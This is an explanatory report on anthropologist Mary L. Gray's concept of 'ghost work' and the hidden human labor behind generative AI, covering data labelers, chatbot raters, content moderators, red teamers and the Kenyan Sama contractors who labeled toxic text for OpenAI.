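# Mary L. Gray on the human labor behind generative AI

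## Who is Mary L. Gray, and what does "ghost work" mean?

Mary L. Gray is an anthropologist who studies how digital technology changes people's working lives. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, she and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" for paid human labor that customers believe is done by software. Other writers have since applied the term to the work of labeling data, rating answers and screening content for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code).

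Gray earned her doctorate in communication at the University of California at San Diego in 2004 and joined the faculty of Indiana University the same year. *Out in the Country* (2009), from her early research, describes how queer teenagers in rural America used media to find one another. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *About Mary's Work*, she became affiliated with Microsoft Research in 2012. There she founded the ethics review board for research on human subjects and chaired it for more than a decade. She became a MacArthur Fellow in 2020.

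In *Status Update*, Gray (2026) told colleagues on June 23 that she would leave Microsoft Research on July 1, 2026, and stay on as a senior fellow at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. An older Microsoft Research profile still lists her as a senior principal researcher, while Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists her as founder of the Resolve Institute, an independent organization that supports community-driven AI.

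### The definition, and the Uber check

In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) start from what they call on-demand work, in which a company cuts a project into tasks and software offers each task to a pool of people, collects the result and pays for it. They regard this way of working as neither good nor bad in itself, but call it ghost work when the people doing it disappear from view. In a May 2019 interview with MIT Technology Review, *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, Gray said the label fits when a service is sold on the idea that software does everything and "no humans" take part. In *The Ghost in the Machine is Not Who You Think* (2021), an episode of the podcast This Anthro Life, she added that the phrase describes work conditions, not workers.

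The book's best-known example concerns a ride in Chicago. A driver, Sam, starts his day by taking a selfie, which Uber's Real-Time ID Check compares with the photo on his record. Uber introduced the check in 2016 to confirm that the driver is the person who signed up. The software can't match the two faces because Sam shaved off his beard the night before, so it suspends his account.

At this point the software sends a request to a person through an application programming interface (API), a set of instructions by which one program can request something from another. The request goes to CrowdFlower, a company that supplies workers on demand, and Ayesha accepts it at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, India. She sees the two photos side by side and a timer running down. If it reaches zero, she earns nothing. She notices the same brown eyes and dimpled cheeks in both photos and clicks "okay."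 Uber pays someone else to review her answer, and if it falls short she loses her fee, with no real way to complain. Sam's account comes back as he pulls up to the curb. His passenger, Emily, sees a car arrive and gets in.

Gray and Suri estimate that roughly 13,000 such checks happen a day, or one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States. They imagined the scene; they had spent time with Ayesha and workers like her, but they write that they never saw her do this task.

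The scene also separates ghost work from gig work, the wider category of earning money job by job. Sam is a gig worker, and Emily knows that he is driving her, but she doesn't know about Ayesha. Gray and Suri don't always keep to this distinction. They cite a Pew Research Center estimate of about 20 million American adults as a count of people in ghost work, but *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes the same survey as covering offline as well as online tasks. The figure therefore includes many people whom customers can see. Matt Bodie made a similar complaint when he reviewed the book for the law journal Jotwell in November 2019. He said the "true heart" of the term was the unseen staff who supply human judgment inside an automated process.

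Others have extended the term toward conventional employers. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* applies it to specialized companies such as Sama and to open platforms where anyone can sign up. The book has some precedent for this, since Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore, gets her tasks through an outsourcing company that supplies staff to a Microsoft platform.

### Labeling, rating and moderating

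Gray told This Anthro Life that there are two kinds of hidden work. In one, people annotate training data, the examples from which a model learns. In the other, they step in while a service is running, as Ayesha does. Accounts of AI labor often fail to distinguish three jobs that span these two kinds of work, partly because the same outsourcing firm (a company that employs staff to do data work for clients) may sell all three, and partly because any of them can involve reading vile material all day.

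Workers label data before a system is put into use. Suppose a company wants a filter that catches violent text. It gathers thousands of passages, and workers give each one a label from a fixed list, say "violent" or "harmless." A training program adjusts the filter until its output agrees with the workers' labels on most of the passages. The filter can then sort new text without the workers. Gray and Suri give the example of a search engine, which needs at least a few hundred pictures labeled "camelback couch" before it can recognize one in a new picture. Justin, a stay-at-home father who did such labeling, first had to find out what a camelback couch was.

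People rate answers as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a chatbot toward the answers people prefer. RLHF begins with a large language model, which has learned to predict and produce text by training on large amounts of it. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a rater would score an answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to favor answers that score well. Raters' choices can therefore affect replies to questions that no rater saw.

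Content moderation takes place on a live service. When a user posts a picture, software removes it if it plainly breaks the rules, and sends it to a person if the case is unclear or another user has complained. Joan, who lives in Houston, judges pictures that users of sites such as Twitter and Match.com have flagged as offensive. Her decision immediately affects that one picture. But moderation can also serve as labeling, since a company can keep a moderator's decisions and use them to train its next filter.

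### How Gray and Suri studied it

The research began in 2013 and took five years. Gray and Suri report more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India, along with dozens of behavioral experiments and analyses of social networks. (The MacArthur Foundation credits them with "thousands of surveys and interviews," which makes the interviews sound far more numerous than they were.) They chose four platforms:

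- Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, an open marketplace for small tasks
- the Universal Human Relevance System, or UHRS, which Microsoft built for its own use
- LeadGenius, a startup whose workers research sales contacts
- Amara, a nonprofit site for captioning and translating video

Finding the workers was difficult because the platforms show a buyer little more than an account number. FPRI's *Ghost Work in Modi's India* (2019) reports that, to find them, the researchers posted paid tasks of their own, then surveyed and visited people who took them. One task asked MTurk workers to report where they lived. According to figure captions in *Ghost Work* (2019), 4,856 workers took it over five weeks in spring 2014.

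The surveys probably undercount the worst outcomes because they were offered as paid tasks, which can't reach people whose accounts the platform has already closed. The interviews do include some people who had lost their accounts. Both authors worked for Microsoft, which owned one of the four platforms. Their fieldwork covers two countries, neither in Africa.

### What they found

Pay was low by American standards. Joan, with years of practice, makes about $40 in a ten-hour day. Only 4 percent of MTurk workers earn more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage, according to the reader's guide. Gray and Suri also write that experienced workers can match the hourly pay of an ordinary service job, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. By Gray and Suri's rule of thumb, about a fifth of a platform's workers do about four fifths of its work. If that holds for MTurk, most of even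 these busiest workers earn less than the minimum wage. The same money buys more elsewhere. Kumuda, who lives in Chennai, makes around $350 a month on MTurk, more than anyone else in her town.

Much of the workers' time is unpaid. They refresh the page for new tasks, look up unfamiliar terms and vet the buyers, and Gray and Suri call the resulting state hypervigilance. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), which tracked what MTurk workers did, supports their account. It found that this kind of watching and searching was the second most time-consuming category of unpaid labor, after chores related to payment. Workers also sometimes go unpaid for tasks they finish. In a 2016 national survey that Gray and Suri ran with Pew, 30 percent of respondents had at least once not been paid for work they did. The reader's guide calls these respondents "gig workers" in one place and people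 "doing ghost work" in another, so the figure is weak evidence about the hidden jobs in particular.

Gray and Suri also met workers in both countries who had lost their accounts and their final pay with no explanation and no appeal. They call this "algorithmic cruelty," meaning harm from a process that can't think, let alone sympathize. Such treatment continued after the book was published. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*, Amazon locked hundreds of MTurk workers out of their accounts starting on May 16, 2024, probably because of a fault in its payments system. In *Algorithms of Suspicion*, Irani found that even when platforms admit such an error and reopen an account, they have not made up the lost earnings.

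Gray and her coauthor were most surprised by how much the workers helped one another. Workers shared tips about good tasks and bad buyers, and kept each other awake while they waited for work to appear, although platform designers had assumed they would be isolated and interchangeable. Roughly a quarter of MTurk workers had come to the site through a friend. The most active workers collaborated the most. Gray made the same point in *What's Going On Behind the API*, a UC San Diego talk for alumni, and argued that the platforms owed as much of their success to this unpaid cooperation as to their software. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), by other researchers, builds on this observation and treats workers' shared learning and survival tactics as part of what keeps AI systems running.

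Money was the most common reason workers gave for staying. In Gray and Suri's 1,729 surveys across the four platforms, between 46 and 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform, said earning money was their main reason. The rest named reasons such as learning a skill or being their own boss. Lakshya, a former mechanical engineer in Delhi, turned to UHRS after an accident left him paralyzed from the waist down and a year of job applications led nowhere. Nobody online could see his disability. Anonymity lets buyers forget they are hiring a person, but it also makes it harder for them to discriminate. Gray and Suri think people's willingness to put up with ghost work mostly shows how poor their alternatives are.

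### Remedies

The book ends with ten recommendations. Several would have platforms let workers communicate and collaborate, let them take their ratings and work history from one site to another, and hold buyers to a shared "good work code." Others, which need governments or unions, include a safety net that doesn't depend on a full-time job, a new legal definition of employment, and union-like bodies that match workers with jobs and settle pay disputes. The book's evidence that a platform can treat people better and stay in business is LeadGenius, which set a minimum wage and promoted some workers to staff positions. Bodie, in Jotwell, found the new definition of employment frustratingly vague, since the book says little about it except that it should not center on full-time work. Gray was more concrete at a 2019 bookstore talk, reported by Harvard Law School, where she said employees of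 the big technology companies should begin by demanding universal healthcare.

### The paradox of automation's last mile

The engineers Gray and Suri met at the start assumed the jobs would soon vanish, once the AI got things right. Gray and Suri answer with a paradox that Gray had already described in *The paradox of automation's "last mile"*, a November 2015 essay on the Social Media Collective research blog. When machines learn to solve a problem that only people could solve before, people lose that work. But the success prompts engineers to take on another need or desire that machines can't yet meet, so they hire people again to help. Gray expected a rapid "creation and destruction of labor markets" as the cycle repeated, and thought the hardest problems in automation were at least several decades from a solution.

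Gray and Suri define the last mile as the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do. They find the same pattern in the 19th-century textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, which paid farm families to finish by hand the shirt details too delicate for the machines. Their modern example is content moderation, which hardly anyone needed until the web created social media, when demand grew beyond what software could handle.

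They cautiously claim that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever be finished, because people keep thinking of new uses for AI. They also make a bolder claim, that the desire to eliminate human labor "always generates new tasks for humans." Neither version implies that the new tasks will be as numerous or as well paid as the old ones, or that they will go to the same people. In 2021 Gray applied the idea to the jobs she had studied, including captioning and translation. She told This Anthro Life that translation software had become "pretty darn good," but she saw no evidence that these tasks were about to be automated away.

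## What has Gray said about generative AI since 2022?

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Gray has written about generative AI mainly on two subjects. With colleagues, she has studied the people who moderate content, label data and deliberately attack AI systems. On her own, she has argued that workers and communities should control the data AI learns from. She has said almost nothing about the people who rate chatbots' answers.

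### Before ChatGPT

Gray was still making the case from *Ghost Work* in a segment of NPR's TED Radio Hour, which the Berkman Klein Center dates to August 26, 2022. She explained that millions of hidden workers keep seemingly automatic apps and services running. In October 2021, she had predicted in GBH's *The People Powering AI Decisions* that this workforce would keep growing. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, illustrated the reason with offensive social media posts, which people can judge case by case, while software needs concrete rules.

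### The people who attack chatbots

Gray's first publications on labor in generative AI concerned red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US military formalized the practice during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later took it up. An AI red teamer might pose as a harasser or a terrorist, write the requests such a person would make, and judge whether the model's answers could do harm. The company can then try to fix any weaknesses before a real attacker finds them.

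In July 2024 Gray and 11 others proposed a research workshop on the people who do AI red teaming. One organizer led red teaming at OpenAI and another led Microsoft's AI red team. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), the group wrote that few researchers, if any, had studied red teaming itself, and that nondisclosure agreements often hide it. They were worried about harm to red teamers, who have to read the disturbing material they get a model to produce.

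Gray had already helped collect evidence on this. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people between June and August 2023 and interviewed 22. All of them moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI systems for a living, and 25 of the 67 did more than one of these jobs. Most of those surveyed (41) spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or producing content. People who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse. The better red teamers got at making a model produce something harmful, the worse they could feel about themselves.

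The study's recommendations, which 14 workers discussed in workshops, include honest job descriptions, tools that each worker can adjust, and a career path. Several workers liked the idea of a career path but doubted they could use it. One said that a training event would reduce the "production hours" that managers used to measure output.

The researchers expected workers to fear being replaced by automation, but found that they didn't. One worker said "no amount of automation" could do the nuanced part of the job. The research took place in the summer of 2023, so it offers little evidence of how workers would view later models. The sample was also fairly privileged. About three quarters were full-time employees, and all had access to professional support such as therapy. Ayesha, who checked Uber drivers' photos at her kitchen table, had neither. The researchers found many of the participants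 with help from technology companies and their vendors, and they warn against applying the findings to volunteers and crowd workers.

Gray and her coauthors took a firmer line on automation in the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (December 2024). They write that the idea that software will soon take over red teaming and other data work "is wrong," because the work requires human judgment about contentious topics and the ethical standards of the public and regulators keep changing. A filter trained on last year's decisions may not match this year's rules. They add that even if software could do all of this work one day, people are doing it now and some are getting hurt.

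The fallback is a good reason to improve working conditions, but it doesn't support the prediction. The changing-standards argument partly supports it, because someone has to decide what the new standards are. But a few people could do that while software applied their decisions to millions of cases, and Gray and her coauthors don't say how many workers they expect the job to need. They also argue that partial automation can make the remaining workers, however many there are, harder to see, and so draw money away from looking after them.

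The essay is also the closest Gray has come to commenting on the outsourcing of chatbot work. She and her coauthors write that outsourced red teaming raises "tragically familiar concerns" from social media. When companies send data work wherever labor is cheapest, they say, workers get fewer legal protections, worse conditions and less secure jobs. They mention ChatGPT only for its "thumbs down" button, which users can click to report bad answers. They regard this reporting as a small piece of unpaid labor, since users can't see whether their reports reach the designers.

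By March 2025 Gray was writing about what automation should do. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, a magazine article she coauthored (Zhang, Suh, et al., 2025), draws its argument from the history of content moderation. Social media companies hired moderators, found them expensive, and turned to software to cut costs and speed up the work. Moderators then had to work faster without more support, and many quit or sued. The article also criticizes the sympathy that moderators received. Because people saw moderators mainly as victims, removing them from the job seemed the obvious remedy, and fewer people thought about improving the job.

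Zhang and colleagues want software to make red teamers more skilled and leave the important decisions to them. For example, an expert could write one attack and have software generate hundreds of variations. Software could also redraw a realistic image in an artistic style to make it less distressing for a worker to judge. Their argument that people will still be needed is weaker. It relies partly on old failures by moderation software, such as removing pictures of women breastfeeding and missing hate speech on Facebook during the Myanmar crisis. Those systems came before ChatGPT, and a language model might well do better.

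In an interview with Jenny Huberman for the Society for Economic Anthropology, Gray also disputed that technology will make human labor obsolete. She argued that some work is beyond AI, so people will probably stay "in the loop" for many years. The society gives no date for the interview. It came after the 2019 book but may predate ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of Gray's view of generative AI.

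### Surveillance or worker power

Gray's fullest statement of her own is the essay *The Future of Workers and AI* (Gray, 2025), which the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, published on March 13, 2025. In it, she turns from the people who make AI to the people whose employers adopt it.

She begins by describing AI as software that makes predictions from huge numbers of past examples. It gives pretty good answers to almost any question, but it gives an answer even when it doesn't have the right one. She writes that it is "built to mansplain with certainty." This matters because much of what people do at work has no obvious answer to look up. People who deliver couches or build cars make quick judgments together, and often find better ways to do things without senior managers ever knowing.

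Gray draws a comparison with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management." Taylor broke manual jobs into separate motions, timed them with a stopwatch and cut the ones that looked wasteful. This made workers far more productive on paper, but Gray writes that in practice no fixed routine could allow for a broken drill press, or for two workers who swapped stations to get around a problem.

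Gray says today's AI tools collect and analyze "every interaction we have at work," whereas Taylor, with his stopwatch, watched one person at a time. Employers can use the results to decide which kinds of work, or which workers, to cut. But the records also contain what workers have learned from one another, and a tool trained on them could help workers do their jobs. She concludes that workplace AI will become either hard-to-resist surveillance for the employer or a source of power for workers, depending on who controls the data.

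Gray wants workers to have the right to bargain collectively over data about their activity at work, and wants a law against employers tracking people outside the workplace. She also thinks workers should help decide what AI tools are for and choose the data that train them. She points to works councils in the European Union, which represent a company's employees in dealings with management. Microsoft and other American multinationals already work with these councils on new tools, but Gray wants workers involved well before a tool is nearly ready for release. She thinks employers would benefit too, because the tools would be better and because heavy monitoring lowers productivity, especially in creative work and teams. She says research supports the point about monitoring, but doesn't name any.

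The argument rests on the assumptions that employers control most of this data today, that laws or unions could change that, and that employers need the data badly enough to bargain for it. Gray calls the data the most valuable bargaining chip workers could get. But she also says that ChatGPT and its rivals are powerful tools for office work even though their makers built them largely from text scraped off the internet, unconnected to any particular workplace. An employer who can buy such a tool has less reason to make concessions. Workers would have more leverage when an employer needs a tool that must learn how their team operates, such as one that plans a hospital ward's shifts.

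There may be outcomes other than oppressive surveillance and worker power. Gray herself says that good bosses can use workplace data to reward people. An employer could also agree to limits on firing people by algorithm while keeping control of everything else.

The essay offers little to the workers in *Ghost Work*. Gray's examples are people with a recognizable workplace, such as couch deliverers, health workers and autoworkers. Someone who labels pictures on MTurk typically has no union or works council, and may not know which company wants the labels. *Ghost Work* did suggest in 2019 that such workers be allowed to take their ratings from one platform to another, so the idea that workers should control records of their work isn't entirely new to her.

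### Project Resolve

Gray's Aspen essay cites a group of community health worker organizations in California as an example of workers in control. The organizations and her research team are designing data trusts, in which a community group looks after sensitive records on behalf of the people the records describe. This is the aim of Project Resolve, which Gray leads.

The project began with COVID-19. In the abstract of *The Banality of Scale*, her 2021 keynote at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Gray drew on an eight-month study of community organizations in North Carolina. The organizations served marginalized Black and Latino communities and had become important sources of health information and vaccine access. She asked what methods, beyond measuring bias in a model, would help people whom data scientists otherwise write off as "data gaps."

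The groups involved have changed since then. In 2022 the Rockefeller Foundation described a collaboration between Microsoft and a coalition of the North Carolina organizations. The California groups appear in the 2025 essay, and a speaker biography for a 2026 meeting of DIA, an association for people who develop medicines, mentions patient advocacy communities. Microsoft's current *Project Resolve* page lists Health Leads, IDEO.org and flok as partners but doesn't name the local groups.

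Suppose a health worker helps a family find food and a safe place to stay. In the trust Gray describes, community organizations keep control of the record of that help, and the family can check how others have used it and withdraw consent. Under the usual arrangement, the worker's organization might give the record to an outside institution, and the family would not know what happened to it. Privacy-preserving software lets the community organizations look for patterns across many families, such as a sudden need for housing, without exposing any one of them. Gray hopes they could use what they learn to manage the next pandemic or climate disaster.

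In March 2025 this was still a plan, since Gray wrote that the groups were creating "blueprints." She doesn't explain who would settle disagreements among the organizations, or what would happen if a family withdrew consent after an AI model had been trained on their record. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the record from a database.

The plan is also an imperfect example for her argument about the workplace. The California organizations already hold their clients' records and are choosing how to share them, while most employees would first have to win control of their data from an employer. The records also describe clients, whose interests can differ from those of the health workers. For example, a client may want to delete a record that a worker needs to prove she did her job.

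Even so, the project shows that Gray's emphasis has moved from how platforms treat hidden workers, the main subject of *Ghost Work*, to who owns and governs the information that people's work produces. The project still concerns hidden labor, since Microsoft lists the "invisible labor" of community health workers among the problems the project should solve. ChatGPT can't have caused the change, because the keynote came a year earlier. Gray has also continued to write about hidden workers, as her papers on red teaming show. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she has founded the Resolve Institute and remains the project's principal investigator.

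She planned to bring these ideas together in a book with the working title "Banality of Scale: When Big Tech, Computer Science, and Human Rights Collide," which was to be the basis for training technologists. During a residency at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in September 2022, she worked on a chapter that used Project Resolve to argue for community-driven innovation. She doesn't appear to have published the book. The keynote abstract and the description of that one chapter indicate its direction but don't include enough detail to judge its argument, and neither mentions chatbots.

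### OpenAI's Kenyan contractors

Gray appears to have made no public comment on the Kenyan contractors Perrigo (2023) described in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. She also appears not to have commented publicly on RLHF or raters, except that *AURA* includes "human feedback" in a list of kinds of content work.

Microsoft, her employer for most of this period, is a major investor in OpenAI. When the TIME story appeared, it had already invested $1 billion and might add another $10 billion, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. There is no evidence that this explains her silence, and she criticized the outsourcing of AI work while she was at Microsoft. Her silence does mean that people who call the Kenyan contractors ghost workers are applying Gray's term themselves.

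## Does "ghost work" describe the Kenyan contractors and the people who rate chatbots?

"Ghost work" describes freelancers on task platforms well and American raters in part. It is a rather poor description of the best-known case, the Kenyans who labeled text for OpenAI, because they were salaried employees of an outsourcing firm. Gray hasn't made these comparisons. This report bases them on the definition in her book.

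### What the Kenyan workers did

GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks. Nobody could clean that much text by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a filter trained on labeled examples. Perrigo reported that in November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail.

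About three dozen people in Kenya labeled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detection tool, later built into ChatGPT, that can block a toxic answer before the user sees it. The company also used the work to help remove toxic text from training data.

Some passages were hard to classify. In March 2022 one worker read an explicit story that left it unclear whether a character had consented, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw doesn't record a reply.

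Sama's workers labeled data, sorting existing text into categories for a filter. This differs from RLHF, in which raters compare a model's answers. The workers also weren't moderating a live service, although they later called themselves content moderators and Condia's *Kenyan content moderators behind ChatGPT ask Parliament to probe Open AI* describes the job as ChatGPT's "content moderation." OpenAI added to the confusion in 2023, when it answered questions about these workers by describing annotation as part of its effort to "collect human feedback."

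### Pay and workload

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total, at $12.50 per hour of work. According to Perrigo, the most junior labelers, who were the majority, earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Senior staff who checked their labels could make up to $2. A junior labeler's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

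Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of it. It also said the $12.50 an hour OpenAI agreed to pay covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, which is a fair objection to treating the whole gap as profit. But even the highest wage Sama named is less than a third of that rate.

Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70, and some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions.

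OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Perrigo's evidence on pay, which included payslips and internal documents, is better than his evidence on counseling, which came mainly from four anonymous employees.

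### Why the contract ended early

Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. That month it had begun a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the pilot began, and that Sama ended the pilot once its East African team raised concerns. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and hadn't opened the ones in that category.

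Employees said their managers gave them another reason. On February 14, TIME published an investigation of Sama's content moderation for Facebook, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The two explanations could both be true, since a company already facing bad publicity over one disturbing contract had more reason to drop another.

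The cancellation spared the labelers more of this material, but most moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the project was "a way to provide for our families."

### The petition and the Data Labelers Association

In July 2023 former Sama workers asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate the company and its work for OpenAI. They said the work had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and insomnia, and that they had received no psychological support, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. By contrast, the four employees in TIME described poor support rather than none.

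Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* lists the petitioners' other demands, including new laws to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, extend the Employment Act to protect outsourced workers, and recognize harmful content as an occupational hazard. OpenAI acknowledged to ITWeb Africa that the work was "challenging" but didn't address the specific claims. Sama replied in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* that it had left content moderation in March 2023 and no longer worked with OpenAI.

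There is no sign that Parliament acted. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions as of August 20, 2026, including one from August 2023 to ban TikTok, but none about Sama, OpenAI or outsourced technology work. The tracker isn't conclusive, since it skips many petition numbers from 2023 without explanation.

Kenya's government has proposed a law that would make it harder for outsourced workers to sue. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that workers could sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya even though an outsourcing firm had employed them. Two months later, according to SOMO's *Kenya*, the government put forward a bill that would make the outsourcing firm answer for such claims instead of its client. The same rule would presumably protect OpenAI from claims by Sama's former staff. Thirty-five workers have challenged the bill in court, and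 Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores companies on working conditions, described it as still before Parliament.

Workers have also organized. *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary by one of the petitioners, includes Mathenge's account of how problems at Sama led to the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The Nairobi-based Data Labelers Association represents a wider group that includes people who find tasks on platforms. It had 1,100 members by June 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). The association wants better pay and mental health care and an end to harsh nondisclosure agreements, 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports. It has also proposed a code of conduct that would give data workers employment contracts, according to the news agency AFP.

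WageIndicator and the association surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers in 2026. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living costs plus expenses such as internet access and insurance. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future, but Sama was laying off more than 1,000 people during the survey, which probably raised that share. The sample is also small.

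The association now also questions how outsiders portray its members. In October 2026 it held a webinar on the politics of research and journalism about data work, announced in ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026). On December 2, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* on Data Workers United, a new initiative to link data workers' campaigns across countries.

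### Raters in the United States

The best evidence on American data workers comes from the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, whose title borrows Gray and Suri's term. The Alphabet Workers Union, a part of that union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. These workers help build big technology companies' products but work for contractors. One of them, Kirn Gill II, rates the quality of search results for Google.

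The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year if the work continues all 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

Much of their time was unpaid, as it was for the MTurk workers in *Ghost Work*. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone with the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would cut effective pay from $15 to under $12 an hour, still well above what most MTurk workers made in Gray and Suri's research.

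These figures are a weak guide to chatbot raters as a group. The respondents did various kinds of data work, and the headline results don't separate people who rate chatbots from people who rate search results or label images. The union also campaigns for these workers, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. With 160 respondents, the survey can show that these conditions exist in the United States, but not how common they are.

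Raters can also lose their jobs abruptly. AFP reports that almost 250 people lost theirs at GlobalLogic, a contractor that helps train Google's Gemini chatbot, after several had complained about pay. AFP doesn't establish that the complaints caused the dismissals.

### Testing the term

Four features of ghost work in Gray and Suri's book can be used to test whether the term fits. The work is hidden from the customer, companies split it into tasks, they find workers on demand through software, and the workers are outside standard employment. The judgments in the table are this report's, not Gray's.

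| Group | Hidden from the customer | Split into tasks | Sourced on demand through software | Outside standard employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama's staff on the OpenAI project | From ChatGPT's users, but not from OpenAI | Yes, into passages of text | No, Sama hired them as staff | Partly: salaried, but with little job security |
| US raters employed by contractors | Mostly | Yes, often with a time limit | Partly: a contractor hires them, then software supplies tasks | Partly: employed, but often without benefits or pay for waiting |
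| Freelancers on platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three groups do work that companies have split into tasks, so this feature barely distinguishes them. Many factory jobs are also split this way.

Whether the work is hidden depends on who counts as the customer. OpenAI, which bought the labels, knew that people were producing them, and at least one worker could ask its researchers a question. ChatGPT's users saw none of this. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so users who assume that software alone is checking an answer may be right, although people labeled the data used to build the filter. Gray counts labeling training data as hidden work, so the Kenyans' work still qualifies despite the delay. But the delay makes their case different from that of Ayesha, who checked a driver's photo while his passenger waited.

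There is also little evidence about what users believe. Ephantus Kanyugi, the Data Labelers Association's vice president, told WageIndicator that people who use ChatGPT don't realize someone is behind it. That is his impression, and neither his group's survey nor the American one included users. The Kenyan contractors have been in the news since January 2023, so "hidden" probably describes them less well now than when they did the work.

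"Ghost work" fits worst in how companies find the workers. Uber's software sent Ayesha a task, which she could accept or decline. Even Kala, the outsourced worker in Gray and Suri's book, gets her tasks from Microsoft's platform. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated contracts with Sama, which assigned its own staff to the project in shifts and for a monthly salary. For *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) did fieldwork at three of Sama's centers in Kenya and Uganda. They describe a model called impact sourcing, in which a firm hires disadvantaged people to reduce poverty and create secure jobs.

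Sama's jobs haven't been very secure, however. Fairwork found in 2025 that employees on fixed-term contracts had paid leave and private health insurance, but even those with several years of service couldn't get permanent contracts. Between contracts, Sama could put them "on the bench," where they waited without pay for a renewal that might not come. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes the same practice in Kenya's outsourcing industry and argues that it stops people from looking for other jobs, since they must stay on call. Being on the bench is like an MTurk worker's wait for the next task, but it can last much longer. Fairwork gathered its evidence after the OpenAI project, from 32 workers it recruited without access to Sama's sites, so the evidence can't show exactly what terms the OpenAI team had.

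Freelancers on platforms meet all four criteria. Digital Humanities Now (2026) notes that labelers often don't know what they are working on, because they get the work through a platform, a subcontractor or both. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now the Data Labelers Association's secretary general, had an even more hidden job. He told 404 Media that he had posed as AI companions in sexual chats with people he took to be lonely Americans, using personas assigned by an algorithm. If the customers believed they were talking to software, his job was as pure a case of ghost work as any in the book, whatever the terms of his contract.

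The label "ghost work" affects which remedies seem relevant, and it can suggest that nobody is legally responsible for the workers. Portable ratings, which Gray and Suri recommend, would do little for someone whose problem is a Sama manager's quota. The Kenyan petitioners asked for better employment law, safety rules and limits on outsourcing. They could name their employer, and under the 2024 ruling workers in their position might be able to sue its client too.

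None of the four criteria covers the psychological harm at the center of the petition, either. Someone who labels pictures of couches for a platform can meet all four without seeing anything disturbing. Sama's staff meet fewer, yet they reported some of the worst injuries.

### Beyond invisibility

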